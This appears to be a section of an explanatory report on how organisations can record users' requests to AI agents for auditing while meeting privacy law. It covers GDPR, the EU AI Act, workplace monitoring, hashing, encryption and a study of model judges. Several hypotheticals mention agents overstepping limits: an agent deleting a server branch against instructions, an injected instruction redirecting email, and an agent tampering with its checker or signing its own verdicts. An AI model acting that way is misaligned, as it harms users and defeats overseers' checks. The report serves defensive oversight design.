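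After the ruling, on 9 July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI opposed the motion on 14 August and denied that it had violated a preservation order. The sanctions could bar it from relying on the sample of 20 million chats (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). By 2 November, the publishers were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide issues without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on sanctions by then.

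The millions of people who wrote the messages were not parties to the case, and many probably didn't know that this could happen. In a survey by DuckDuckGo, only 25 per cent of respondents knew that courts or police could subpoena chatbot records, CyberInsider reports. DuckDuckGo markets its products on privacy, so it has an interest in such findings.

An organisation that records users' requests so it can check its agents against them could receive a similar order. If a lawsuit began before the records were due to be deleted, the organisation would have to keep any that might be relevant.

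### What the GDPR demands

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. It applies to any information about an identifiable person, which clearly includes a request stored beside Dana's email address. Five of its rules matter most here:

| Rule | What the organisation must do | Example for a request log |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) | State why it collects the data, and avoid incompatible uses later | It can't simply use requests recorded for checking tool calls to rate its staff |
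| Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) | Collect only what that purpose needs | It may have no reason to keep a conversation that led to no tool call |
| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | Stop keeping data that identifies people once the purpose no longer needs it | It needs a deletion date that it can justify |
| Erasure, Article 17 | Delete data when the person asks, in certain cases | Dana can ask it to delete a request that it no longer needs |
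| Special categories, Article 9 | Avoid processing health data and other sensitive kinds unless an exception applies | It needs an exception to store the sentence about the biopsy |

The organisation also needs a legal ground under Article 6 for keeping the log. Consent is a weak ground for employers, because staff may not feel free to refuse. An employer would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in checking what its agents do, but it would have to weigh that interest against the privacy of the people in the log.

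Article 9 is harder to satisfy because a legitimate interest is not among its exceptions. The special categories of data it covers include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, trade union membership and sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent, certain duties under employment law, and the need to bring or defend a legal claim. The exception for legal claims would probably not justify storing everyone's requests in case of a dispute.

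In Zaman and Garimella's study, the categories that match Article 9 add up to about 14 per cent of the messages with personal information, or nearly 5 per cent of all messages. This estimate is rough, because the study defines disclosure broadly and one of the categories mixes ethnicity with citizenship. Even so, a company that stores thousands of requests a day should expect to store some sensitive data. It can't excuse this by saying that most of the log is harmless. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that one sensitive item can bring a whole set of data under the prohibition if the company collects the set together and can't separate the items.

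The right to erasure has exceptions too. An organisation may refuse to delete data it needs for a legal claim or to meet a duty under EU or national law. If Dana is in a dispute with her employer about a deleted branch, the employer can probably keep the requests relevant to the dispute, but this doesn't justify keeping her message about the biopsy. Erasure also conflicts with the hash chains that protect a log from tampering, because they are designed to reveal when a record has been removed.

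The people a user mentions also have rights. If Dana writes "tell the team that Priya is off because her son is ill", the log contains health data about a child who has never used the agent. Priya could ask for its deletion, but she would first have to learn that the record exists. Article 14 of the GDPR generally requires organisations to inform people whose data they obtained from someone else, but makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort.

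A logging vendor usually acts as a "processor", which may handle the data only on the instructions of the organisation that hired it. Article 28 requires a contract that sets this out. A vendor that used the requests to improve its own products would be acting for its own purposes and would need its own legal ground.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, but for most of these systems it doesn't specify that the logs must include the user's words. A system is high-risk mainly because of its use, for example in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. An agent that tidies Git branches would not normally count as high-risk.

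Three articles deal with logging:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record "events" over its lifetime. The events must help people to identify risks, follow how the system performs after its sale, and monitor its operation.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
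- Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Article 12 lists the required log contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events matter.

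In some cases, the user's words may be necessary to meet the Act's aims. Suppose a recruiter tells a screening agent to "leave out anyone who might want parental leave soon". An event log would record which applicants the agent rejected but might not show that the recruiter told it to discriminate. A provider could reasonably decide to log such instructions. But the Act doesn't require every provider to store every prompt, so a company can't cite it as a blanket reason to do so. The six-month minimum also doesn't apply where other EU or national law provides otherwise, and both articles specifically mention data protection law.

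These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For high-risk AI in certain products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

### Rules on monitoring employees

An employer can also use a log of each employee's name, words and working times to monitor staff, whatever its reason for keeping the log. Germany and the state of New York treat such monitoring very differently.

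In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which employees elect to represent them, a say over technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. An employer with a works council would therefore almost certainly need its agreement before recording requests under employees' names.

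In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their private accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see what they typed. An employer that recorded the prompts could not have made that argument.

New York mainly requires employers to give notice. Under section 52-c of the state's Civil Rights Law, a private employer that monitors employees' email, internet use or other electronic communications must tell them in writing when it hires them and obtain their acknowledgement. It must also post the notice where they can see it. The law doesn't give employees a vote on the monitoring or limit what the employer may record.

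The AI Act adds a rule if the employer analyses the log with AI. It classifies systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, and employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using one.

### How a record can help the user

A request log can also protect the user whose requests it records. Suppose a colleague finds that the branch `feature/search` has disappeared from the server and blames Dana, whose account the agent used. The tool log links the deletion to her. But her message "only the ones on my laptop" shows that she had told the agent to leave the server alone, so the agent was at fault. If the request log contained only "clean up old branches", her employer could at least conclude that the instruction was unclear.

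The record of a request can also count against the user. If she typed "delete everything on the server", she couldn't blame the agent for doing so.

An employer might produce only the messages that hurt Dana. In the EU, Article 15 of the GDPR reduces this risk by giving her a right to a copy of her personal data. Participants in a study by Karnam and colleagues used this right to obtain years of their ChatGPT conversations. But she can't obtain a message that the recorder missed or that the employer has already deleted, so a short storage period may harm her if a dispute begins late.

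### Whether recording deters people from asking

People may ask an agent for less, or leave out details it needs, if their requests are recorded. Dana might move her meetings by hand if she knew her manager could read the request. Christakis argues that uncertainty about confidentiality makes users censor themselves and avoid some of the most valuable uses of chatbots. But nobody seems to have tested whether people give an agent fewer or different requests when an employer records those requests.

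The nearest workplace evidence is a field experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026). Almog hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, and they could earn a contract extension based on an evaluator's feedback. The workers followed the recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on them, and their performance suffered. They were worried about their image rather than about revealing secrets, but a request log would also let an employer see how much someone relies on AI.

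In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues studied how surveillance affects ordinary internet use. They sent 827 people in Switzerland 19 prompts over six weeks, and each time randomly chose whether to show them an account of how companies or governments collect data. After seeing one, people felt less comfortable searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details online. However, people who saw more of these accounts were not reliably less comfortable than those who saw fewer, so the effect may be short-lived. The study also measured how comfortable people said they felt, not what they then did.

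Older studies that Festic and colleagues review did measure behaviour. After the US National Security Agency's surveillance was revealed in June 2013, traffic to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, and people made fewer Google searches for sensitive terms. They were reacting to government surveillance, which people may fear more than an audit log at work.

*I, Robot?* (2025) is a diary by someone who logged their own speech for seven months to personalise an AI communication aid. Within two weeks, they noticed that they were avoiding certain words and phrases. This is one person's experience, and the device recorded everyday conversation, which is more intrusive than recording work requests.

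Other evidence suggests that many people share sensitive information with chatbots despite the privacy risk. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from a chatbot service that told users it might publish what they wrote. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that some users still shared personal and sensitive information. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users and found that 82 per cent considered chatbot conversations at least sensitive, but that people's behaviour didn't match their concern. Neither study rules out a deterrent effect, because people who were deterred might have avoided the service or left out their most private questions.

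The effect probably depends on who reads the log. A stranger who reads an anonymous chat can do little to Dana, but her manager can affect her pay and promotion. An employer that wants honest, detailed requests therefore has a practical reason to limit who can search the log and to tell staff what those people may look for.

### What a log without requests still reveals

An organisation can't avoid these problems just by leaving out the requests, because tool calls contain personal information too. If Dana's agent moves a calendar entry called "Biopsy, St Mary's", that name may appear in the tool's arguments or results. A call that sends an email usually contains the whole message. The research on inferring requests from calls found that even a list of calls can reveal much of what the user wanted.

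Many tool calls are searches, and Zaman and Garimella compared how much searches and chat messages reveal about a person. They had a model infer the personal traits of 212 participants in India from their ChatGPT messages and, separately, from their Google searches. The model inferred religion and income better from the searches (F1 scores of 0.75 against 0.71 for religion, and 0.62 against 0.56 for income). It inferred age, education and voting preference better from the messages. The participants typed these searches themselves, and an agent's searches may reveal less, but short queries without any explanation were enough to build a profile.

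The GDPR applies to a tool log that can be linked to a user, even if the log contains none of the user's words. The organisation that keeps the log has to justify its contents, limit who can read it and decide when to delete it.

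## Ways to store less and still be able to check

An organisation can check tool calls without keeping every request in full, but each way of storing less leaves some later questions unanswered. Suppose Dana types this to an agent that manages her appointments and sends email:

"Move my biopsy from Thursday to Friday and email the new time to sam@example.com. Leave my work calendar alone, because my manager doesn't know I'm ill."

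The request contains two permissions, a limit and a reason. A checker needs the permissions and the limit but not the reason, which is the part Dana would least like a colleague to read.

### One request in six forms

The recorder could store any of these:

- Full text: both sentences as Dana typed them.
- Redacted text: the same sentences with the email address blanked out.
- Statement of scope: a short list of what the agent may and may not do.
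- Keyed hash: a short value computed from the text and a secret key.
- Encrypted text: unreadable bytes, with the key held in another system.
- Verdict alone: "covered" or "not covered", from a checker that read the text and then discarded it.

The table shows what an auditor could learn from each stored form of the request. A signature or hash chain can protect any of these forms against changes, so the last column covers only the form itself.

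| Stored form | Was this call covered? | What exactly was asked? | Has the record been changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Yes, as far as the words settle it | Yes | Can't tell |
| Redacted text | Only if the answer doesn't depend on a removed detail | Partly | Can't tell |
| Statement of scope | Yes, if the statement is accurate | No | Can't tell |
| Keyed hash | No | Only confirms a text that someone else supplies | Yes, with the text and the key |
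| Encrypted text | Yes, after decryption | Yes, after decryption | Yes, unless the person who changed it had the key |
| Verdict alone | Only what the checker decided at the time | No | Can't tell |

### Redacted text

Pattern-based redaction looks for strings with a recognisable format and replaces them. PostHog applies it to the explanations that agents write for their tool calls. Its software replaces email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, card numbers and US Social Security numbers with `[redacted]` before it sends the text. The same treatment would turn Dana's request into this:

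"Move my biopsy from Thursday to Friday and email the new time to [redacted]. Leave my work calendar alone, because my manager doesn't know I'm ill."

Redaction leaves in the biopsy and the secret because they are ordinary words with no special format. It removes the address, which an auditor may need. If an injected instruction made the agent email the new time to a stranger, the redacted request wouldn't show that the recipient was wrong.

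A language model could look for revealing sentences instead of patterns. But Dana's second sentence contains both her reason and her limit. If the model removed that whole sentence, a change to her work calendar would no longer break any recorded rule.

Redaction doesn't necessarily make the text anonymous either. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. According to the draft, several details can identify a person if nobody else in that setting has the same combination. In one of its examples, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. Similarly, a colleague who noticed that Dana was away on Friday might recognise her from the redacted request. The draft lists colleagues and rogue employees among the people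 who might be able to identify someone. It also treats a whole dataset as personal data if some of its records identify people and the organisation doesn't handle those records separately.

### A statement of scope

A statement of scope leaves out the reason altogether. A model in the host could write one as soon as Dana submits her request:

```json
{
  "allow": [
    { "action": "move", "appointment": "apt-3192", "to": "2026-10-09" },
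    { "action": "email", "recipient": "sam@example.com", "content": "new time" }
  ],
  "deny": [
    { "action": "change", "calendar": "work" }
  ]
}
```

Code can compare a call with this list, as it can with the scopes in Nelson's protocol. The log no longer contains the word "biopsy", but anyone who can look up appointment `apt-3192` in the booking system can still see what it is for.

Any mistake in the translation becomes permanent once the recorder deletes the text. If the model had left out the rule about the work calendar, the checker would approve a change to that calendar. An auditor comparing the change with the statement would find nothing wrong, and only Dana would remember that she had forbidden it. The host can reduce this risk by showing her the statement while her own words are still on the screen, or by keeping the text for a few days in case she complains.

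### Hashes and secret keys

The recorder can store only the SHA-256 hash of a request instead of its text. If Dana later produces a copy of her message, an auditor can confirm that it matches the original by hashing the copy and comparing the result with the stored hash.

A plain hash gives little protection to a predictable request. Suppose a support worker types "Close the account of customer 483920" and the log keeps only the hash. Anyone who knows how such requests are worded can hash the sentence with every number from 000000 to 999999. An ordinary laptop can compute all million hashes within seconds, and one will match the hash in the log. Dana's full message is harder to guess, but "Move my biopsy from Thursday to Friday" would be easy. With 200 medical procedures and 20 ordered pairs of weekdays, there are only 4,000 sentences of that form to try.

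Signed receipts can have this weakness too. Farley's Acta format has an optional field for data too large to embed in a receipt. The field holds a plain SHA-256 hash, the data's size and, optionally, a preview of the first 256 characters. Dana's message is only about 150 characters long, so a preview would contain all of it. Farley's draft forbids raw prompts in receipts, so an implementer who included a preview of a user request would break that rule.

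The recorder can prevent guessing by adding a secret to the calculation:

keyed hash = HMAC-SHA-256(key, request)

salted hash = SHA-256(salt ‖ request)

HMAC is a standard way to combine a secret key with a hash function. A salt is a new random value that the recorder generates for each record, and ‖ means the two texts are joined. A 16-byte salt has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so an attacker without the salt can't test even one guessed sentence by trying every possible salt. If the attacker obtains the salt, a million guesses are enough again, so the salt must be kept secret and stored separately from the log.

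Using one key for the whole log also means that identical requests produce identical hashes, so a reader could tell that Dana sends the same message every Thursday without knowing what it says. Using a fresh salt for each request prevents this.

If only the employer has the HMAC key, Dana needs the employer's help to prove that her copy of a message is genuine. She can prove it to anyone who trusts the log if the recorder gives her the salt for each record. But if the employer has no copy of the text, she can withhold a message that would count against her.

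Farley's draft includes a way to reveal one part of a record while hiding the rest. Each field gets its own salt of at least 16 bytes and its own hash. Software then combines these hashes in pairs until a single value, the root, is left for the signed receipt. Suppose a recorder split Dana's request into four fields called `action`, `limit`, `reason` and `recipient`. Leaving out some technical details, and with H for the hash function, the root would be:

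root = H( H(action, limit), H(reason, recipient) )

If an auditor needs to know only who was supposed to get the email, the employer supplies:

- Sam's address and its salt
- the hash of the `reason` field
- the combined hash of `action` and `limit`

The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the one in the receipt. A match shows that the address was in the original record, and the auditor learns nothing about the biopsy.

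### Encrypted text and a separate key

Encryption keeps the exact words but hides them from the people who run the log. The recorder generates a random key for the request, encrypts the text and sends the key to a separate service with different administrators. To read the request, an auditor needs both the encrypted text and the key. Common methods such as AES-GCM also detect tampering, because decryption fails if someone without the key has altered the stored bytes.

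A checker that judges calls as they happen can get the text from the recorder before encryption, so nobody has to use the key service unless a question comes up later.

To erase a request, the organisation destroys that request's encryption key. This makes every copy of the encrypted text unreadable, including copies in backups that are hard to edit. Destroying the key doesn't help if someone has kept a copy of it or has pasted the decrypted text into an email.

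The organisation must also choose how much each key covers. With one key per user, it can erase everything Dana ever wrote in a single step, but it can't erase the biopsy message alone. With one key per request, it can destroy the key to that message and keep the messages about a disputed branch deletion. Farley's salts involve a similar choice. The draft permits deriving them from one master secret per person if erasing that secret can't affect anyone else's records, but it recommends a fresh random salt for each field.

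### Erasing a request from a hash-chained log

Suppose record 2 of a hash-chained log contains the full text of Dana's request, and her employer has to erase the text. Doing so would break the chain, and an auditor would get the same warning as if someone had tampered with the log.

This conflict doesn't arise if the text was never in the chain:

| Place | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
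| Record 2 in the chain | A random record number, the salted hash of the request, and the hash of record 1 | Unchanged |
| Text store | Encrypted request, with Dana's name | Deleted |
| Key service | Encryption key and salt | Destroyed |

The chain still verifies because record 2 hasn't changed. Its salted hash remains, but nobody can test guesses against it without the salt. Dana's name must also be stored outside the chain, or the record would still show that she asked for something. The tool log may also show that the agent moved an appointment for her, so the employer has to deal with that separately.

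An employer could misuse this method to hide evidence. If the agent had changed Dana's work calendar against her instructions, destroying the key would remove the proof that she had forbidden it. Whenever the employer erases a text, it should add a record to the chain with the date, the reason and the person who approved it. That person shouldn't belong to the team that runs the agent. An auditor still couldn't recover the text, but could notice an erasure that came shortly after a complaint.

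### What European authorities say about hashes and encryption

Hashing or encrypting a request doesn't take it outside the GDPR. The most detailed recent guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, finalised in July 2026. A blockchain is a hash-chained record that many participants usually copy and maintain together. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB suggests that the protective measures could be useful for any blockchain with personal data. Its reasoning about hashes and keys is equally relevant to an audit trail.

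The guidelines cover several ways of hiding the original data:

| Stored form | Position while the secret exists | After the organisation destroys the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted text | Still personal data | Unintelligible, until someone breaks the encryption |
| Salted or keyed hash | Still personal data | Nobody should be able to link it to the original |
| Plain hash | Generally too weak for personal data on a public blockchain | There is no secret to destroy |
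| Perfectly hiding commitment | Can confirm the original data | Useless, once the original data is gone too |

The second and third columns assume that the method is sound and the secret has never leaked. The EDPB adds that even perfectly implemented encryption will become outdated if the chain is kept indefinitely.

A commitment is a value that ties someone to a text without revealing it. It is perfectly hiding if the value could equally well have come from any text, so that even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the right one. A salted SHA-256 hash isn't perfectly hiding, because it hides the text only as long as no computer can search through all the possible salts, which no known computer can.

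The EDPB prefers that organisations keep personal data off the blockchain. If some must go there, its guidelines recommend a pointer, a commitment or a keyed hash, with the data stored confidentially elsewhere. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), if someone asks for erasure and deletion from the chain is impracticable, the organisation must make the remaining data effectively anonymous. This includes erasing any outside data that would identify the person indirectly. The organisation can't refuse the request on the ground that its technology makes deletion impossible.

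It is less clear whether a leftover hash counts as anonymous. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a law firm's commentary, criticises the guidelines for giving too little detail on when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous. Until regulators or courts settle the point, an organisation would be safer deleting the hash too if its log allows deletion.

The draft on anonymisation covers companies that hold data they can't read. Suppose Dana's employer pays a vendor to store encrypted requests but keeps the keys. If the vendor works on the employer's behalf, the EDPB doesn't accept that the data is anonymous for the vendor, because the employer's ability to identify Dana counts for both of them. An independent recipient that sets its own purposes, such as a research institute, judges from its own position whether the data is anonymous. But it has to consider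 whether it could realistically get help from someone who can decrypt the text. A contract that forbids such help carries less weight than a legal ban.

### Checking on the user's device and discarding the text

An organisation can avoid a second database of requests if the check takes place where Dana typed hers. The host on her laptop would work like this:

1. It keeps her messages in memory while the agent works on the task.
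2. When the agent proposes a call, a checker on the laptop compares the call with the messages.
3. The host signs a verdict with the call's identifier and sends it to the tool proxy.
4. The proxy forwards the call only if it receives a valid verdict that permits it.
5. The host deletes its copy of the messages when the task ends.

The proxy can then enforce the verdict without receiving the word "biopsy". If the agent runs on a remote model, however, the model's provider still receives the whole conversation, so this arrangement only avoids creating an extra copy. The checker also has to run on a laptop, which may mean using a smaller and less accurate model.

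The employer also has to trust the laptop. An agent that can run commands on it might tamper with the checker or sign its own verdicts, so the signing key should be in a separate program that the agent can't reach. The host shouldn't delete the text after the first call, because Dana may later add a limit that makes sense only with her first message.

A verdict should include as little as possible about its reasons. "Blocked because the user is hiding an illness from her manager" would expose the private details the record is meant to leave out, whereas a fixed code such as `calendar_excluded` reveals much less. The record should also identify the version of the checker and its rules. Farley warns against treating "allow" as proof that the tool then ran, because proving that requires a second record made after the call.

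The main weakness of storing only verdicts is that nobody can review a wrong one. In Anthropic's small test of auto mode, the classifier let through about 9 of 52 overeager actions. In a log of verdicts alone, those 9 would look like authorised actions. Better checkers would reduce the number, but nobody could tell from the log by how much. A user who remembered what they had typed could complain, but would have no record to support them.

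### Keeping flagged sessions longer

A compromise is to keep every text for a short time and only suspicious ones for longer. The recorder could flag a session when the checker blocks a call or is unsure about one, when a scan finds a possible prompt injection, or when the user reports a problem. An organisation might choose these periods, which are invented for illustration:

| Record | Ordinary session | Flagged session |
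|---|---|---|
| Encrypted text and its key | 7 days | 180 days |
| Statement of scope | 90 days | 180 days |
| Tool call and verdict | 1 year | 1 year |

Suppose the organisation receives 10,000 requests a day and flags 1 per cent of them. At any time it would store

9,900 × 7 + 100 × 180 = 87,300

request texts. Keeping everything for 180 days would mean storing 1.8 million, about 20 times as many. The short period also limits what a thief could steal or a court could order the organisation to hand over, though a legal duty to preserve evidence would override the schedule.

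Most of the lost evidence would come from sessions where the checker made a mistake that nothing flagged. If it wrongly approves a change to Dana's calendar and she discovers the change two weeks later, the text is already gone. The remaining texts also misrepresent the checker's accuracy, because they come mostly from sessions in which something already seemed wrong. The organisation can correct for this by keeping a random sample of ordinary sessions. Keeping 50 a day for 180 days instead of 7 would add 8,650 texts to the store.

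Users should be able to flag a session themselves and should be told how long they have to do it. A flag shouldn't count against anyone, since a checker may be unsure only because a request was unusual.

### Logging who reads the text

While the text exists, the organisation can control access to it. The key service could release a key only after an auditor names the tool call under investigation and gives a reason. It would then record who read the text and when. For health information or other sensitive subjects, it could also require a second person's approval.

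If requests can be looked up only by tool call, an administrator also can't search them for a colleague's name or the word "biopsy". This fits the EDPB's advice that organisations should limit access to what each purpose requires, even on a blockchain closed to the public.

An access log makes it easier to discover that an authorised person has read something out of curiosity, if somebody else reviews the log, but it doesn't prevent this. Notifying Dana whenever someone opens her request would also help, because she would probably know whether they had a reason to. The organisation may have to delay the notice during an investigation into misconduct.

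### How reduced records affect a checker's judgment

A checker may judge the same action differently when it has less information about it. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured this in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, using language models that judge other agents' work. They hid parts of what the agent had done but left the task description alone, so the study doesn't directly test reduced user requests. It is still the closest evidence on how a shortened record affects a judge's decisions.

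The material came from four existing benchmarks and comprised 2,203 cases, most of them records of one agent's work and some of them pairs to compare. The judges had to assess matters such as whether a step was correct, whether the agent had acted safely, or which of two attempts was better. Sheshanarayana and Goli prepared each case in three views: the original record, a version with evidence hidden, and a version with the hidden evidence put back. They hid evidence in three ways:

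- They replaced several small steps with one larger action.
- They showed that an agent had delegated work and what came back, but not the work itself.
- They replaced the earlier part of the history with a marker and kept the recent part.

Seven models judged every view. The main measure, the failure rate, is the percentage of judgments correct on the original record that became wrong or unusable once the evidence was hidden. It was 31.0 per cent for combined steps, 30.9 per cent for delegated work and 20.3 per cent for shortened histories. Restoring the evidence corrected 85.5 per cent of these failures and spoiled 5.2 per cent of the judgments that had stayed correct.

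The way the models had to judge made a large difference. These are the results for combined steps:

| Method | Total failures | Wrong answers | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 16.4% | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| First assess whether the evidence is sufficient | 34.5% | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Assess the evidence, then review that assessment | 49.3% | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The direct method has the lowest total but the most wrong answers. With the other two methods, the models declined to answer more often. This is usually better for an auditor, who can then request the full text, than a confident wrong answer that ends the inquiry. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because each method starts from its own set of correct judgments.

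In a fourth method, the judge could ask for missing parts of the record. This method failed in 25.0 per cent of cases with combined steps, so being able to ask didn't guarantee that a model asked for the right thing.

A further test with two models and two of the benchmarks compared different amounts of restored evidence. It looked only at judgments that had already failed:

| What the judge received on the second try | Failures corrected |
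|---|---|
| The same reduced record again | 22.5–33.1% |
| The order of actions and the names of the tools | 34.0–53.9% |
| The complete hidden evidence | 73.6–82.5% |

The middle row resembles a log that lists the tools an agent used but leaves out arguments, results and text. Such a log helped, but much less than the full record. In the first row, the judges corrected up to a third of the failures without any new information, which suggests that some of the failures were random. The main failure rates probably include some of this randomness too, since the study counts only judgments that were correct at first, and any random change in those adds to the failures.

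The judges also made many mistakes when they saw the full original records. Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy on these records, averaged across the possible answers, ranged from 56.9 to 76.5 per cent, depending on the benchmark.

Sheshanarayana and Goli suggest keeping evidence in a form that can be selectively restored. For Dana's request, the everyday audit could check the tool call against the statement of scope. The auditor could answer "can't tell" and then ask for the key to this one message, if the employer hadn't destroyed it yet.
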